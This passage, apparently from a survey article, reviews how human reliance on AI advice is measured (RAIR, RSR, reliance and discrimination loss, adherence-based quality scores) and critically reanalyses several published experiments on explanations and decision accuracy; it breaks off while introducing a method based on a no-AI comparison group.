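With the plain bonus, which comes closest to the original experiment, RAIR was lower with highlighting than with advice alone. Haduong and Smith note that this contrasts with the earlier result, and suspect that the highlighting lowered people's trust in the advice because it marked words such as "is" as signs of a genuine review. Their statistical models found no clear effect of explanations on RAIR, so the experiment is better read as a failure to reproduce the benefit than as evidence of harm.

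ChatGPT's explanations did better. With the plain bonus, they raised both RAIR and RSR, which a change in willingness to switch can't do by itself. Over the whole experiment, people who read them gave more correct final answers than either of the other groups (p < .001 for both). It isn't obvious why they helped, because the researchers asked ChatGPT to justify a label they supplied, and it could have justified the opposite label for the same review. In their models, explanations in general were also associated with a lower RSR, so the improvement needs confirming.

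Under the time limit, RAIR and RSR both fell significantly among people who read ChatGPT's explanations (p < .01 for each). Haduong and Smith attribute the worse results under time pressure to heavier reliance on the AI, and one participant reported just going along with it. But heavier reliance should raise RAIR. The fall in both rates means that people adopted less correct advice and more incorrect advice, which suggests poorer judgement, perhaps because they were rushing. They spent about 20 seconds on each review, although they had 30.

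People with more trust in the AI had a lower RAIR and a higher RSR, the reverse of the earlier finding.

### Examples in place of highlighting

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, compared highlighting with another style of explanation, examples. Their 274 participants named the species of bird in 12 photographs, with a reference picture of each species, and the AI was right on 7. Besides the AI's answer, one group saw highlighting on the parts of the photograph that had influenced the answer. Another saw the two training images that the model treated as most similar to the photograph, and a third saw those images with highlighting. The two middle columns of figures in the table are calculated from the published averages.

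| Format | RAIR | RSR | RAIR + RSR − 1 | d′ | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 41.1% | 88.8% | 0.30 | 1.0 | 66.9% |
| Highlighting | 33.1% | 83.7% | 0.17 | 0.5 | 65.5% |
| Similar images | 49.0% | 79.3% | 0.28 | 0.8 | 65.4% |
| Similar images with highlighting | 50.4% | 72.7% | 0.23 | 0.6 | 63.4% |

The two formats with similar images had the highest RAIR and the lowest RSR. Someone using only RAIR would recommend showing examples, while someone using only RSR would recommend no explanation. Every format achieved complementary performance on average, so the yes-or-no definition again does not distinguish them. On the combined measures, no explanation format did better than giving no explanation. Similar images came close on the simple difference but were further behind on d′.

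The evidence that examples lower RSR is stronger than the evidence that they raise RAIR. Together, the two formats with examples had an RSR between 1 and 25 points lower than no explanation (95% interval). Their RAIR was significantly higher than with highlighting, and than with highlighting and no explanation combined, but Casolin and colleagues report no significant gain over no explanation alone. They also chose their comparisons after the experiment.

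In a second task, participants guessed what the AI would answer for four new photographs. When the AI was wrong, people who saw good examples correctly guessed its answer more often than people who saw good highlighting, yet they also followed its mistakes more often, much as people had with the transparent house-price models.

Average RAIR and RSR depend on whether they are calculated over cases or over people. Suppose one participant has a single correctable mistake and leaves it, while another has two and corrects both. RAIR is 67% over all three cases, but the average of the two people's rates is 50%. Casolin and colleagues average over people so that those who make more mistakes don't count for more. They assign 50% to anyone who has no cases of the relevant kind, which they regard as neutral, but in a group whose average RSR is near 80%, every 50% pulls the average down. If participants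 without relevant cases are more common with one format than another, the assigned values can create a difference between formats.

In *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023) instead filled such gaps in RAIR with the group's average. They also used bird photographs and examples, with more encouraging results. RAIR was 57.8% with bare advice and 66.0% with examples, and RSR was 64.9% with bare advice and 74.6% with examples. The simple difference rose from 0.23 to 0.41. The increases in RAIR and RSR were not significant among the 94 people in the analysis, so this pattern may be due to chance.

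Differences between the examples may also explain the contrast. Casolin and colleagues left the species off their images to avoid giving people information that highlighting doesn't contain. In the other experiment, the examples showed birds of the species the AI had named alongside the most similar birds of another species, each labeled with its class. Participants could compare the photograph with both and check the AI's answer.

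Participants also learned from the examples. People who saw them improved by 0.63 right answers on average between a test of eight photographs before the main task and another afterwards, while people given advice alone got slightly worse (p = .04 for the difference). This benefit can be left out of RAIR and RSR, because someone who has learned to recognise a crow names it correctly before seeing any advice, and if the AI then agrees, the case counts towards neither rate.

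## Losses against a rational decision-maker: three earlier experiments analysed again

RAIR, RSR and the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance all depend on whether the advice turned out to be right, which the person could not know when deciding. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and objects to it with an example. Two loan applications contain the same details, and the AI predicts in both cases that the borrower will repay. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By these measures, a loan officer who followed the AI both times relied on it appropriately in the first case and over-relied in the second, although the two applications were identical.

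Fok and Weld prefer what they call strategy-graded reliance, in which following the AI is appropriate whenever there is good reason to expect it to do better than the person. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI in one of the very rare cases where it is wrong, this counts as over-reliance under the outcome-graded definition but as appropriate reliance under the strategy-graded one, because the AI was much more likely to be right.

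The sensible choice depends on what the person knows. Someone who knows only that the AI is right more often than they are can do no better than follow it every time, but they may do better if they also look at the case, as photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. The AI's recommendation can also help. If the AI almost never raises a false alarm, a person can accept its alarms and spend their time checking its all-clears.

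People can also score almost perfectly on outcome-graded reliance and still decide badly. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both always recognise when the AI is right and accept its answer, and otherwise they answer for themselves. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. With the AI, they reach only 82% and 55%, despite relying on it almost flawlessly. Fok and Weld advise researchers either to adopt the strategy-graded definition or to stop using the term "appropriate reliance" and measure overall performance.

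### Comparing people with an ideal decider

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* that researchers should judge a strategy by comparing people's results with the best anyone could have achieved with the information available at the time. In 2024, the same team proposed a way to do this for reliance and used it to reanalyse three well-known experiments.

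The team also argued that a rate of over-reliance doesn't distinguish people who follow the AI too often from people who follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. They added that the usual rates ignore how much accuracy each choice loses. Suppose a person rejects the AI in a type of case where it is right 51% of the time and they are right 49% of the time. Over 100 such cases, they lose 2 right answers on average. If the AI is right 99% of the time and they are right 50%, they lose 49.

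The team therefore imagines an ideal decider who receives the person's own answer and the AI's answer and must choose one. This decider knows how often each is right in every type of case they can tell apart. The method then measures everything in payoff, which may be money, points or simply right answers:

- reliance level: the share of disagreements in which the final answer is the AI's (in a sequential design, the switch fraction)
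- rational baseline: the payoff from always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer, whichever is higher
- rational benchmark: the payoff of the ideal decider, who chooses case by case
- value of complementation: the benchmark minus the baseline, which is the most that choosing between the two answers can add
- mis-reliant benchmark: the payoff of an ideal decider who has to follow the AI as often as the person did, but picks the best cases for it

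The last of these splits the person's shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (rational benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / value of complementation

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − actual payoff) / value of complementation

In the worked example, people and the AI each score 70 alone, so the baseline is 70. We assume for now that the ideal decider can tell every case apart and therefore chooses correctly in all 40 disagreements. This gives a benchmark of 90 and a value of complementation of 20.

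With format A, people follow the AI in 10 of the 40 disagreements. An ideal decider who also followed the AI 10 times would do so only when it is right, and would keep the person's answer in the other 30 disagreements, where that answer is right 20 times. Adding the 50 cases in which the person and the AI were both right from the start gives 80 correct decisions. With format B, people follow the AI in 26 disagreements. An ideal decider who followed it that often would follow right advice 20 times but would also have to follow wrong advice 6 times, and would finish with 84 correct decisions.

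| Worked example | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 25% | 65% |
| Rational baseline | 70 | 70 |
| Rational benchmark | 90 | 90 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | 80 | 84 |
| Actual right answers | 76 | 76 |
| Reliance loss | (90 − 80)/20 = 0.5 | (90 − 84)/20 = 0.3 |
| Discrimination loss | (80 − 76)/20 = 0.2 | (84 − 76)/20 = 0.4 |

People lose 0.7 of the value of complementation with either format, but for different reasons. The ideal decider follows the AI in half of the disagreements. People with format A follow it much less often, so a designer might start by telling them how accurate the AI is. People with format B follow it somewhat too often, but they lose more by following it in the wrong cases, so they need help telling right advice from wrong.

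A person can have a low discrimination loss without good judgement. Someone who never follows the AI has a loss of 0, because they can't follow it in the wrong cases. A useful comparison is therefore with someone who follows the AI equally often but picks the cases at random. In the worked example, random choice gives 70 right answers at any reliance level. People with format A scored 6 points above random choice out of a possible 10, and people with format B scored 6 out of a possible 14. By this comparison too, people with format A chose their cases better.

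### Hotel reviews and a much better AI

Lai and Tan tested how much different formats of help from a model improve people's decisions, using the fake-review task that Schemmer and colleagues later adopted. They used 320 hotel reviews and a simple model that classified about 87% of them correctly. Each format had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each, so every review received five answers per format. Participants earned 5 cents per review and 40% more for a right answer. One group worked without help, and the other groups saw the help before giving any answer.

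| What people saw | Right final answers |
|---|---|
| The review only | 51.1% |
| The AI's verdict | 61.9% |
| The verdict and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The verdict and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| AI alone | 87.0% |

Lai and Tan concluded that people do better when the help points them more strongly towards the AI's answer, but lose some control over the decision. They also found that highlighting words raised accuracy almost as much as stating the AI's accuracy did. They measured trust as the fraction of decisions that agreed with the AI, which was 78.7% with highlighting. With random words highlighted, it was 73.4%, significantly higher than with the AI's verdict alone.

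These gains look less impressive in the 2024 reanalysis. Its rational baseline, following the AI every time, would have beaten every format in the table. The benchmark was only slightly higher than the baseline because people's own answers were hardly more accurate than chance, and so gave an ideal decision-maker little extra information. The team concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance.

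With highlighting, the published averages of 78.7% agreement with the AI and 72.5% accuracy imply that people followed about 79% of the AI's correct verdicts and 74% of its wrong ones. They therefore rejected about a fifth of the correct advice and only about a quarter of the wrong advice, which was much rarer.

The team also found that reliance loss was similar with highlighting and with the accuracy statement, but discrimination loss was lower with the statement. They suggest that knowing the AI's accuracy helped people recognise cases where it did better than they did. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the statement was the same for every review, so people could not tell from it alone which verdicts were wrong. They may have combined it with their own confidence, overriding the AI only when they felt sure.

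The difference in loss may also look larger than it is, because the denominator is small. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, a perfect choice between the two answers would be right about 94% of the time, only 7 points above the baseline. The 2.1-point gap in accuracy between the two formats would then be a difference in loss of about 0.3.

Similar gaps between people and AI still occur. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a benchmark covering specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. AI beat human raters on it by about 19 percentage points on average. After tests of two kinds of assistance with more than 420 people, the paper recommends designs that help people recognise when to override the AI.

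### Law-school questions and an equal AI

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had noticed the same problem in earlier research. They listed experiments in which explanations had improved people's decisions, including the income and house-price experiments described above, and found that in every one the AI would have done better alone. They therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each had a real chance to correct the other.

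They ran experiments with 1,626 people on beer reviews, book reviews and questions from the US Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The reanalysis covers only the LSAT. Each participant answered 20 questions with four options, and learned after each whether they were right. The AI was right on 65% of the questions, and people in a pilot study on 67%. About 100 people saw each of these formats:

- the AI's answer and its confidence
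- the same, with an argument for the AI's answer
- the same, with arguments for its two most likely answers
- an adaptive format, with one argument when the AI was confident and two when it was not

Because no available method could generate reasonable explanations for these questions, one of the researchers wrote the arguments, drawing on a test-preparation book.

People achieved complementary performance with every format, but adding explanations to the confidence score did not significantly improve performance over the score alone (p = .64 for a single argument, for example). People who read an argument for the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations had persuaded people to accept the AI's answers whether or not they were correct, and attributed the lack of improvement to this over-reliance.

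In the reanalysis, people again beat the baseline with every format, but closed only a small part of the gap between the baseline and the benchmark. They followed the AI more often than the ideal decider would have, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but the resulting reliance loss was small with every format. Nearly all the shortfall was discrimination loss. Explanations did not significantly reduce either loss.

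Following the AI too often can cause only a small loss if, in the extra cases, the person's own answer would do about as well as the AI's. With four options, for instance, switching from one wrong answer to another doesn't change the score. A simple count of how often people follow the AI gives such a switch the same weight as any other.

The two analyses therefore suggest different remedies. If over-reliance is the problem, a designer might warn people about the AI's mistakes so that they trust it less. A general warning will help little if the problem is poor discrimination between good and bad advice, because people will reject both. The team recommends explanations that show where the AI tends to succeed and fail, instead of ones that show only how it reached its answer.

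Bansal and colleagues had come close to this conclusion themselves. Their adaptive format made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but their final answers did not become more accurate. The researchers pointed out that doubting the AI helps only if people can then find the right answer. People also had to spot the AI's high-confidence errors without any help from the format.

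Fok and Weld argue that AI explanations rarely help because most don't let people check the answer. In a maze task, a person who sees the AI's path can quickly confirm that it leads to the exit, but highlighted words in a review don't prove that the AI's answer is right. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier studies, and only the five with explanations that allowed checking showed a clear benefit. Three others, including two from Bansal and colleagues, showed complementary performance, but the explanations may not have contributed to it. Checking an answer is one of the few direct ways to reduce discrimination loss, because it shows the person whether that particular piece of advice is right.

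### Re-arrest predictions in two forms

In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021), laypeople predicted whether offenders would be arrested again within three years. The cases came from 3,523 real offenders in Pennsylvania, 42% of whom were arrested again in that time. The AI was a statistical model like the risk assessment tools that some US courts use. *Beyond AI advice*, which reused part of the data, reports 531 participants who each judged 40 offenders. Participants learned what had happened to the first 14 offenders and saw the model's risk estimate for the others.

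The experiment tested whether people anchor on the model's estimate, meaning that they start from that number and adjust too little. One group saw the estimate from the start (a concurrent design), and the other answered before seeing it (a sequential design). Both groups gave a probability of re-arrest and a yes-or-no prediction for every offender.

Participants often predicted that someone would be re-arrested even though they had put the probability well below 50%, so researchers can't infer one answer from the other. People who answered before seeing the model's estimate then moved their probabilities substantially towards it, but rarely changed their yes-or-no predictions. Their reliance on the model therefore seems substantial when measured by probabilities and very small when measured by yes-or-no predictions. Fogliato and colleagues suspect that this happened because they showed only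 the model's probability and never its yes-or-no prediction.

The researchers found no evidence of anchoring. Accuracy was nearly identical in the two groups, and the people who had answered first ended up significantly closer to the model's estimates, whereas anchoring would have left them further away. Participants with the model's help still did worse than the model alone on every measure.

For the reanalysis, the team scored both kinds of prediction with the same rule:

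payoff = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a re-arrest and 0 otherwise, so a yes-or-no prediction earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The team found that people earned more when predicting probabilities, and concluded that they were better at that task.

This conclusion depends heavily on the scoring rule. Someone who knows nothing and always answers 50% earns 0.75 per case, as much as someone who gets 75% of the yes-or-no predictions right. A second finding is more convincing because it compares people within each task. People who had the model's help gave better probabilities than unaided people, but their yes-or-no predictions were only about as good. This fits the original finding that people revised their probabilities but mostly kept their yes-or-no predictions.

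The team also questioned whether the two groups had performed equally well, even though their payoffs were equal. The group that saw the estimate from the start had a slightly higher baseline, so it had improved less on that baseline. People who answered first had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first may therefore have helped people follow the model about as often as they should, without helping them judge when to follow it.

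The evidence for this is thin. The team repeated the analysis with a cruder version of the ideal decider and reports in the appendix that the other group then had the better reliance loss, although it says all its conclusions hold. The method also assumes that a person adopts either their own answer or the AI's. When answers are probabilities, people can choose a value between the two, and the team acknowledges that the method doesn't yet cover these answers.

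### What the ideal decider can see

All three reanalyses depend on how much the ideal decision-maker knows. In theory, it knows how often the AI and the person are right in each type of case, but researchers have to estimate those rates from the recorded cases. If each combination of case and answers occurs only once, they cannot calculate a meaningful rate.

The team handles this by estimating an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, they treat the recorded data as the whole truth. An ideal decider who has seen a review only once then "knows" how it turned out, and always picks the right answer if either the person or the AI gave it. This is overfitting, which means mistaking the accidents of one data set for general rules. For the lower bound, they group similar cases and let the ideal decider know only which answer is usually better in each group. To avoid making the groups too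 fine, they check that the resulting strategy also works on cases they held back.

The main results of the reanalyses use the upper bound. But a decider who always knows which answer turned out to be right is judging by hindsight, which the ideal decider was introduced to avoid. On the LSAT, for example, someone who could recognise all 20 questions from the data would know the answers. The lower bound is therefore the more important test. With it, the team still found that discrimination loss was much larger than reliance loss on the LSAT, and that people's answers added little to the AI's on the hotel reviews.

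In other experiments, the choice of bound could change the diagnosis. Suppose the ideal decider in the worked example sees only the two answers and whether the AI is confident or unsure. In the 40 disagreements, the AI is right in 15 of the 20 cases where it is confident and 5 of the 20 where it is unsure. The best strategy is to follow the AI when it is confident and the human when it is unsure, which gives 80 right answers. If the decider sees only the two answers, it has no reason to prefer either, and the benchmark falls to 70.

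| Worked example: what the ideal decider can see | Benchmark | Format A: reliance loss and discrimination loss | Format B: reliance loss and discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is right | 90 | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.4 |
| Whether the AI is confident | 80 | 0.5 and −0.1 | 0.3 and 0.1 |
| Only the two answers | 70 | undefined | undefined |

The main problem with format B is that people choose the wrong cases under the first benchmark and follow the AI too often under the second. The negative loss for format A means that people chose their cases better than the AI's confidence alone would allow, so they must have used something else, such as their own knowledge. The method cannot calculate losses under the third benchmark because there is no value of complementation to divide by.

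In their 2025 paper, Guo and colleagues defend the upper bound by pointing out that it limits what people can achieve with the given information, whether they decide rationally or not. It can therefore show whether a better format could help. But a large discrimination loss doesn't prove that participants overlooked something they could have used. The rational decision-maker learns from the answers of hundreds of people, while Lai and Tan's participants saw only three practice reviews, so part of the loss may come from information they were never given.

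The method also needs each person's own answer without AI help, but two of the three experiments, on hotel reviews and the LSAT, never asked people in the AI-assisted groups for one. The team's formulas instead draw this answer from the distribution of human answers to the same case. That can be reasonable for averages, since people were assigned to groups at random. But the reliance level then compares a person's final answer with one someone else might have given, so it no longer measures whether that person changed their mind.

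The reanalyses make little use of the method's ability to weight some errors more heavily than others. For the hotel reviews and the LSAT, every right answer scores 1 and every wrong one 0. But the LSAT participants earned 30 cents for each right answer, plus a bonus of $1, $2 or $3 if they reached 30%, 50% or 85% overall. Someone just below a threshold had much more to gain from the next right answer than this scoring reflects.

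### Newer work on what an AI can add

In their 2025 paper, Guo and colleagues extend the ideal decider so that designers can ask, before choosing a format, how much information the AI has that people don't already use.

complementary value of the AI = benchmark with people's answers and the AI's − benchmark with people's answers alone

A low value means either that the AI's predictions carry little information about the outcome or that people's answers already reflect that information. Researchers can also reverse the comparison to find out what people's answers add to the AI's predictions. If they don't know how much each mistake matters, they can check whether the result holds across a broad family of scoring rules. The paper again warns about overfitting and recommends testing the estimates on held-out data.

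The researchers then tested the idea in an experiment with online workers. An AI with more complementary information improved people's decisions more. They also compared explanations based on SHAP, a common method that divides a prediction among the features behind it. Some people saw an ordinary SHAP explanation, and others also saw one that showed how each feature affected what the AI could add to human judgement. Relative to people who had no AI, this second group reduced their errors more than those who saw only the ordinary explanation or no explanation. This supports the advice from the LSAT reanalysis, although a fall in errors doesn't by itself show which of the two losses became smaller.

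*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also distinguishes a signal's value when used optimally from the value people get from it, since they may misread the AI or give it too much or too little weight. A better score on a standard test shows that the AI is more valuable on its own, but the improvement helps a person only if it makes the AI more valuable in combination with what that person already knows.

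Such benchmarks have not replaced grading by outcome, the approach behind RAIR and RSR. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in 2026 use that approach.

The choice of benchmark also affects whether an experiment counts as a success. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) compares the best single decision-maker on average, which corresponds to the rational baseline, with the best available answer in each case, which corresponds to the overfitted upper bound. In the worked example, 76 right answers are 6 above the first benchmark and 14 below the second, so people achieve complementary performance only by the first. The two benchmarks are equal only if one decision-maker gives the best available answer in every case. But if all groups judge the same cases, changing the benchmark moves every group's score by the same amount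 and leaves the ranking of the formats unchanged.

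## Experiments that never ask for a first answer

RAIR, RSR and the losses in the previous section all depend on what people would have answered without the AI, but experiments with a concurrent design don't collect that answer.

Researchers have good reasons to choose this design. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *AI-Assisted Decision-making* that many real users don't make an independent decision first, because showing the recommendation at once is simpler and saves time. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) add in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people may anchor on their first answer.

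The price is that researchers lose sight of the AI's influence. Casolin and colleagues criticise earlier research on explanations for never comparing reliance with decisions that people made free of the AI's influence. In a two-option task, the eight patterns of a sequential experiment collapse into four outcomes:

| Worked example: outcome | Patterns it combines | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|---|
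| Correct adherence: followed right advice | 111 and 011 | 58 | 66 |
| Wrong adherence: followed wrong advice | 000 and 100 | 12 | 20 |
| Correct override: rejected wrong advice | 101 and 001 | 18 | 10 |
| Wrong override: rejected right advice | 010 and 110 | 12 | 4 |

### How adherence limits accuracy

Schoeffer and colleagues examine what researchers can still learn from these four outcomes. They call the agreement fraction "adherence" and show that it limits how accurate people can be.

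Their example has ten yes-or-no decisions and an AI that is right on seven. A person who follows every recommendation gets seven right, and one who overrides them all gets three right. A person who follows exactly seven could get all ten right by following the seven correct recommendations and overriding the three wrong ones. Each wrong recommendation they follow means they also override a correct one, so they get two fewer answers right. Their accuracy could therefore be 100%, 80%, 60% or 40%, all with 70% adherence.

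Schoeffer and colleagues give the general range as three separate cases, which absolute values reduce to two lines:

lowest possible accuracy = |adherence + AI accuracy − 100%|

highest possible accuracy = 100% − |adherence − AI accuracy|

People can reach 100% accuracy only if their adherence equals the AI's accuracy. They can beat the AI only if their adherence is higher than twice the AI's accuracy minus 100%. This threshold is 40% for an AI that is right 70% of the time and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time. If people followed a 90% accurate AI in only three quarters of cases, their adherence alone shows that they did worse than the AI would have done by itself. People with high adherence can still beat the AI, as long as they override it at least occasionally.

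Equal gains in accuracy can also come from opposite changes in behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who follow a 70% accurate AI half the time and are right half the time. One kind of explanation lowers their adherence to 30% and another raises it to 90%, but both raise accuracy to 60%. With the first explanation, people follow the AI only when it is right. With the second, every override is a mistake, and accuracy rises only because people follow a fairly good AI more often.

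People may also beat the AI by luck. Someone who follows seven of the ten recommendations, chosen at random, has an 18% chance of getting more than seven right. If the AI is right on 60 of 100 decisions and a person follows 95 recommendations at random, the chance of beating it is about 31%, because the result depends on only five overrides. A narrow win over the AI is therefore weak evidence of good judgement when people rarely override it.

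### Recovering the four outcomes

Many papers report adherence, final accuracy and the AI's accuracy but not the four outcomes. For two-option tasks, a reader can work them out. Adherence is correct plus wrong adherence, final accuracy is correct adherence plus correct overrides, and AI accuracy is correct adherence plus wrong overrides. The sum of these three figures contains correct adherence three times and each of the other outcomes once. Since all four outcomes add up to 100%,

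correct adherence = (final accuracy + adherence + AI accuracy − 100%) / 2

This gives (76 + 70 + 70 − 100) / 2 = 58% for format A and (76 + 86 + 70 − 100) / 2 = 66% for format B. The remaining values follow by subtraction.

The formula fails when there are more than two options, because a person can then override a wrong recommendation and still give a wrong answer. This adds a fifth outcome, and three published figures are no longer enough to separate the five outcomes.

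### A score for the quality of reliance

Schoeffer and colleagues turn the range into a score, Q, for how well people choose which advice to follow:

Q = (final accuracy − lowest possible accuracy) / (highest possible accuracy − lowest possible accuracy)

A person who chooses as well as possible at their level of adherence scores 1, and one who chooses as badly as possible scores 0.

| Worked example | Format A | Format B | AI ignored |
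|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 70% | 86% | 60% |
| Possible accuracy at that adherence | 40–100% | 56–84% | 30–90% |
| Final accuracy | 76% | 76% | 70% |
| Q | 36/60 = 0.60 | 20/28 = 0.71 | 40/60 = 0.67 |

Format B scores better on Q, but format A scores better on discrimination loss. The score in the last column is more troubling because it rates people with format A below people who never looked at the advice, even though the advice raised the format A group's accuracy from 70% to 76%.

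This happens because the formula for Q reduces to different shares at different levels of adherence. When adherence is above the AI's accuracy, Q equals the share of overrides that are correct. When adherence is at or slightly below the AI's accuracy, Q equals the share of wrong advice that people override. When adherence is very low, below 100% minus the AI's accuracy, Q equals the share of followed advice that is right. Format A scores 18 out of 30. Format B scores 10 out of 14 because people overrode the AI only 14 times and were right in 10 of them. They also accepted 20 of the 30 wrong recommendations, but this doesn't lower their Q. People who ignore the AI score 20 out of 30 because they already had the right answer in 20 of the cases where the AI was wrong.

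The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows the same problem with real data. People overrode 43.8% of wrong advice with the bare verdict and 35.4% with the richest format. Adherence was just below the AI's accuracy in both groups, so these percentages are also the values of Q. Someone who followed the same share of advice at random would have scored 0.35 with the bare verdict and 0.26 with the richest format. Both groups were therefore about 0.09 better than random, so the lower Q is not a sign that the richest format made people choose worse.

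Q depends on the AI's accuracy, which appears in both limits of the range in its formula. Schoeffer and colleagues state that Q depends only on adherence and final accuracy and "is not influenced by the AI accuracy", so that researchers can compare it across experiments with different AIs. But if adherence is 70% and final accuracy is 76%, Q is 0.60 with a 70% accurate AI, 0.65 with an 80% accurate one and 0.80 with a 90% accurate one. The score for choosing at random also varies. When adherence is above the AI's accuracy, that score is 1 minus the AI's accuracy, or 0.30 with a 70% accurate AI and 0.10 with a 90% accurate one. Schoeffer and colleagues may mean that Q adjusts for the range of possible results, which it does, but this doesn't make it independent of the AI.

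The paper also proposes F-scores, which engineers use to evaluate classifiers. Here, precision is the share of followed advice that was right, and recall is the share of right advice that people followed. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower value. In the worked example, it is 0.83 for format A and 0.85 for format B. F0.5 gives precision more weight, for tasks in which accepting wrong advice is the more serious mistake. It reverses the order, with 0.83 for A and 0.80 for B. Someone who accepts every recommendation gets an F1 of 0.82, almost as high as for format A, because F-scores give no direct credit for overriding wrong advice.

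### Two experiments on explanations

Schoeffer and colleagues apply their framework to published experiments to see whether each explanation format changed how often people followed the AI or how well they chose. The first, *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021), compared static explanations with interactive ones. Schoeffer and colleagues use only the part in which the cases resembled those the AI had learned from, and infer that the AI was about 67.4% accurate. The second, a 2024 experiment on fairness by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, used an AI that was right 57.1% of the time. Participants saw no explanation, explanations that highlighted features relevant to the task, or explanations that highlighted gendered features.

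The last column of the table is calculated from their formula and shows what random choice would score at the same adherence.

| Format | Adherence | Final accuracy | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Q | Q for random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static explanations (2021) | 85.9% | 61.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Interactive explanations (2021) | 87.9% | 60.7% | 2.7% | 9.4% | 0.22 | 0.33 |
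| No explanation (2024) | 59.6% | 59.5% | 21.4% | 19.0% | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Task-relevant features (2024) | 61.0% | 56.9% | 19.4% | 19.6% | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Gendered features (2024) | 56.5% | 58.0% | 22.2% | 21.3% | 0.52 | 0.44 |

In the 2021 experiment, people followed the AI in nearly nine cases out of ten and were no better than chance at choosing which advice to reject. Interactive explanations hardly changed either behaviour. Part of the fall in Q from 0.29 to 0.22 also comes from a small simplification. Schoeffer and colleagues infer an AI accuracy of 67.7% for one group and 67.0% for the other, then use the average for both. With each group's own figure, Q would fall from 0.28 to 0.24.

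They conclude that the participants over-relied, because adherence was well above 67.4%, which they call the optimal level. But that level is optimal only for people who can tell right advice from wrong. If these participants had rejected more advice without getting better at recognising the AI's mistakes, they would have become less accurate. Following a random 67.4% of the advice gives an expected accuracy of about 56%, while following all of it gives 67.4%.

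In the 2024 experiment, the explanations mainly changed how often people followed the AI. Adherence rose by 1.4 points when the explanations highlighted task-relevant features and fell by 3.1 points when they highlighted gendered ones. Q fell slightly with both kinds of explanation. Schoeffer and colleagues rate the gendered explanations above the task-relevant ones on both adherence and quality, but the difference in Q is only 0.02 and they give no margin of error. The original experiment found that explanations did not help people tell when to override the AI. Final accuracy was highest without any explanation, even though the gendered explanations brought adherence closest to the supposed optimum.

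Q was higher in the second experiment partly because its AI was less accurate, which would raise the score from random choice by about 0.10. The remaining difference suggests that people also chose somewhat better there. Schoeffer and colleagues instead attribute the higher Q to general factors, such as easier tasks or different participants.

### Estimating the missing answer with a cognitive model

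The framework leaves open how much of people's adherence the advice caused. Tejeda and colleagues try to estimate this from concurrent data by reconstructing what each person would probably have answered alone.

Their participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as car, truck, dog and cat. The AI highlighted categories in a grid, using darker colours for those it rated more likely. The researchers trained three versions of the AI, one less accurate than people on average, one about as accurate and one more accurate. The 60 participants in the concurrent experiment each worked with one version. They alternated between blocks of 48 photographs with the AI and 16 without it, rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and learned the right answer after every photograph.

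The model works in two steps. From the photographs that people classified alone, it estimates each person's ability and each photograph's difficulty. Together, these give the probability that a particular person would classify a particular photograph correctly without help. The model then assumes that people keep an answer the AI confirms, and that when the AI disagrees they either keep their own answer or switch to the AI's. For photographs the AI gets right, this means

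probability of a right final answer = p + (1 − p) × s

where p is the probability that the person would have been right alone and s is the probability of switching when the AI disagrees. If someone would have been right 60% of the time alone and is right 80% of the time when the AI is right, s must be 50%. The researchers let s vary with the AI's version, its confidence and the person's own confidence, which the model also has to estimate for the photographs people saw with advice.

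To check the results, Tejeda and colleagues ran a sequential experiment with 75 other people and observed their switching directly. The pattern matched the model's estimates closely but not exactly. In both experiments, people switched more often when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when they had a more accurate version of it. The researchers also compared people's strategies with a random sample of all the strategies the model allows. People's average strategy did better than 97% of the sampled strategies with the least accurate version of the AI, 87% with the middle version and 92% with the most accurate. Tejeda and colleagues credit this partly to the feedback and partly to the task, since most people are expert at recognising everyday objects and know when they have failed to recognise one.

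Two of the model's assumptions could matter in other experiments. The model treats every wrong category as equally likely, although someone who fails to recognise a truck is surely more likely to answer "car" than "cat". If the AI makes the same natural mistake, the model will count some of the agreement as switching. The model also assumes that, at given levels of confidence, people are as likely to switch to wrong advice as to right advice. This is plausible when people see only a coloured grid, but if they see an explanation that exposes the AI's mistakes, the model would miss the effect that the researchers wanted to measure.

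### Comparing people with a group that had no AI

A simpler method needs only a second group of people who judge the same cases without advice:

acceptance rate = (share choosing the AI's answer with advice − share choosing it without) / (100% − share choosing it without)

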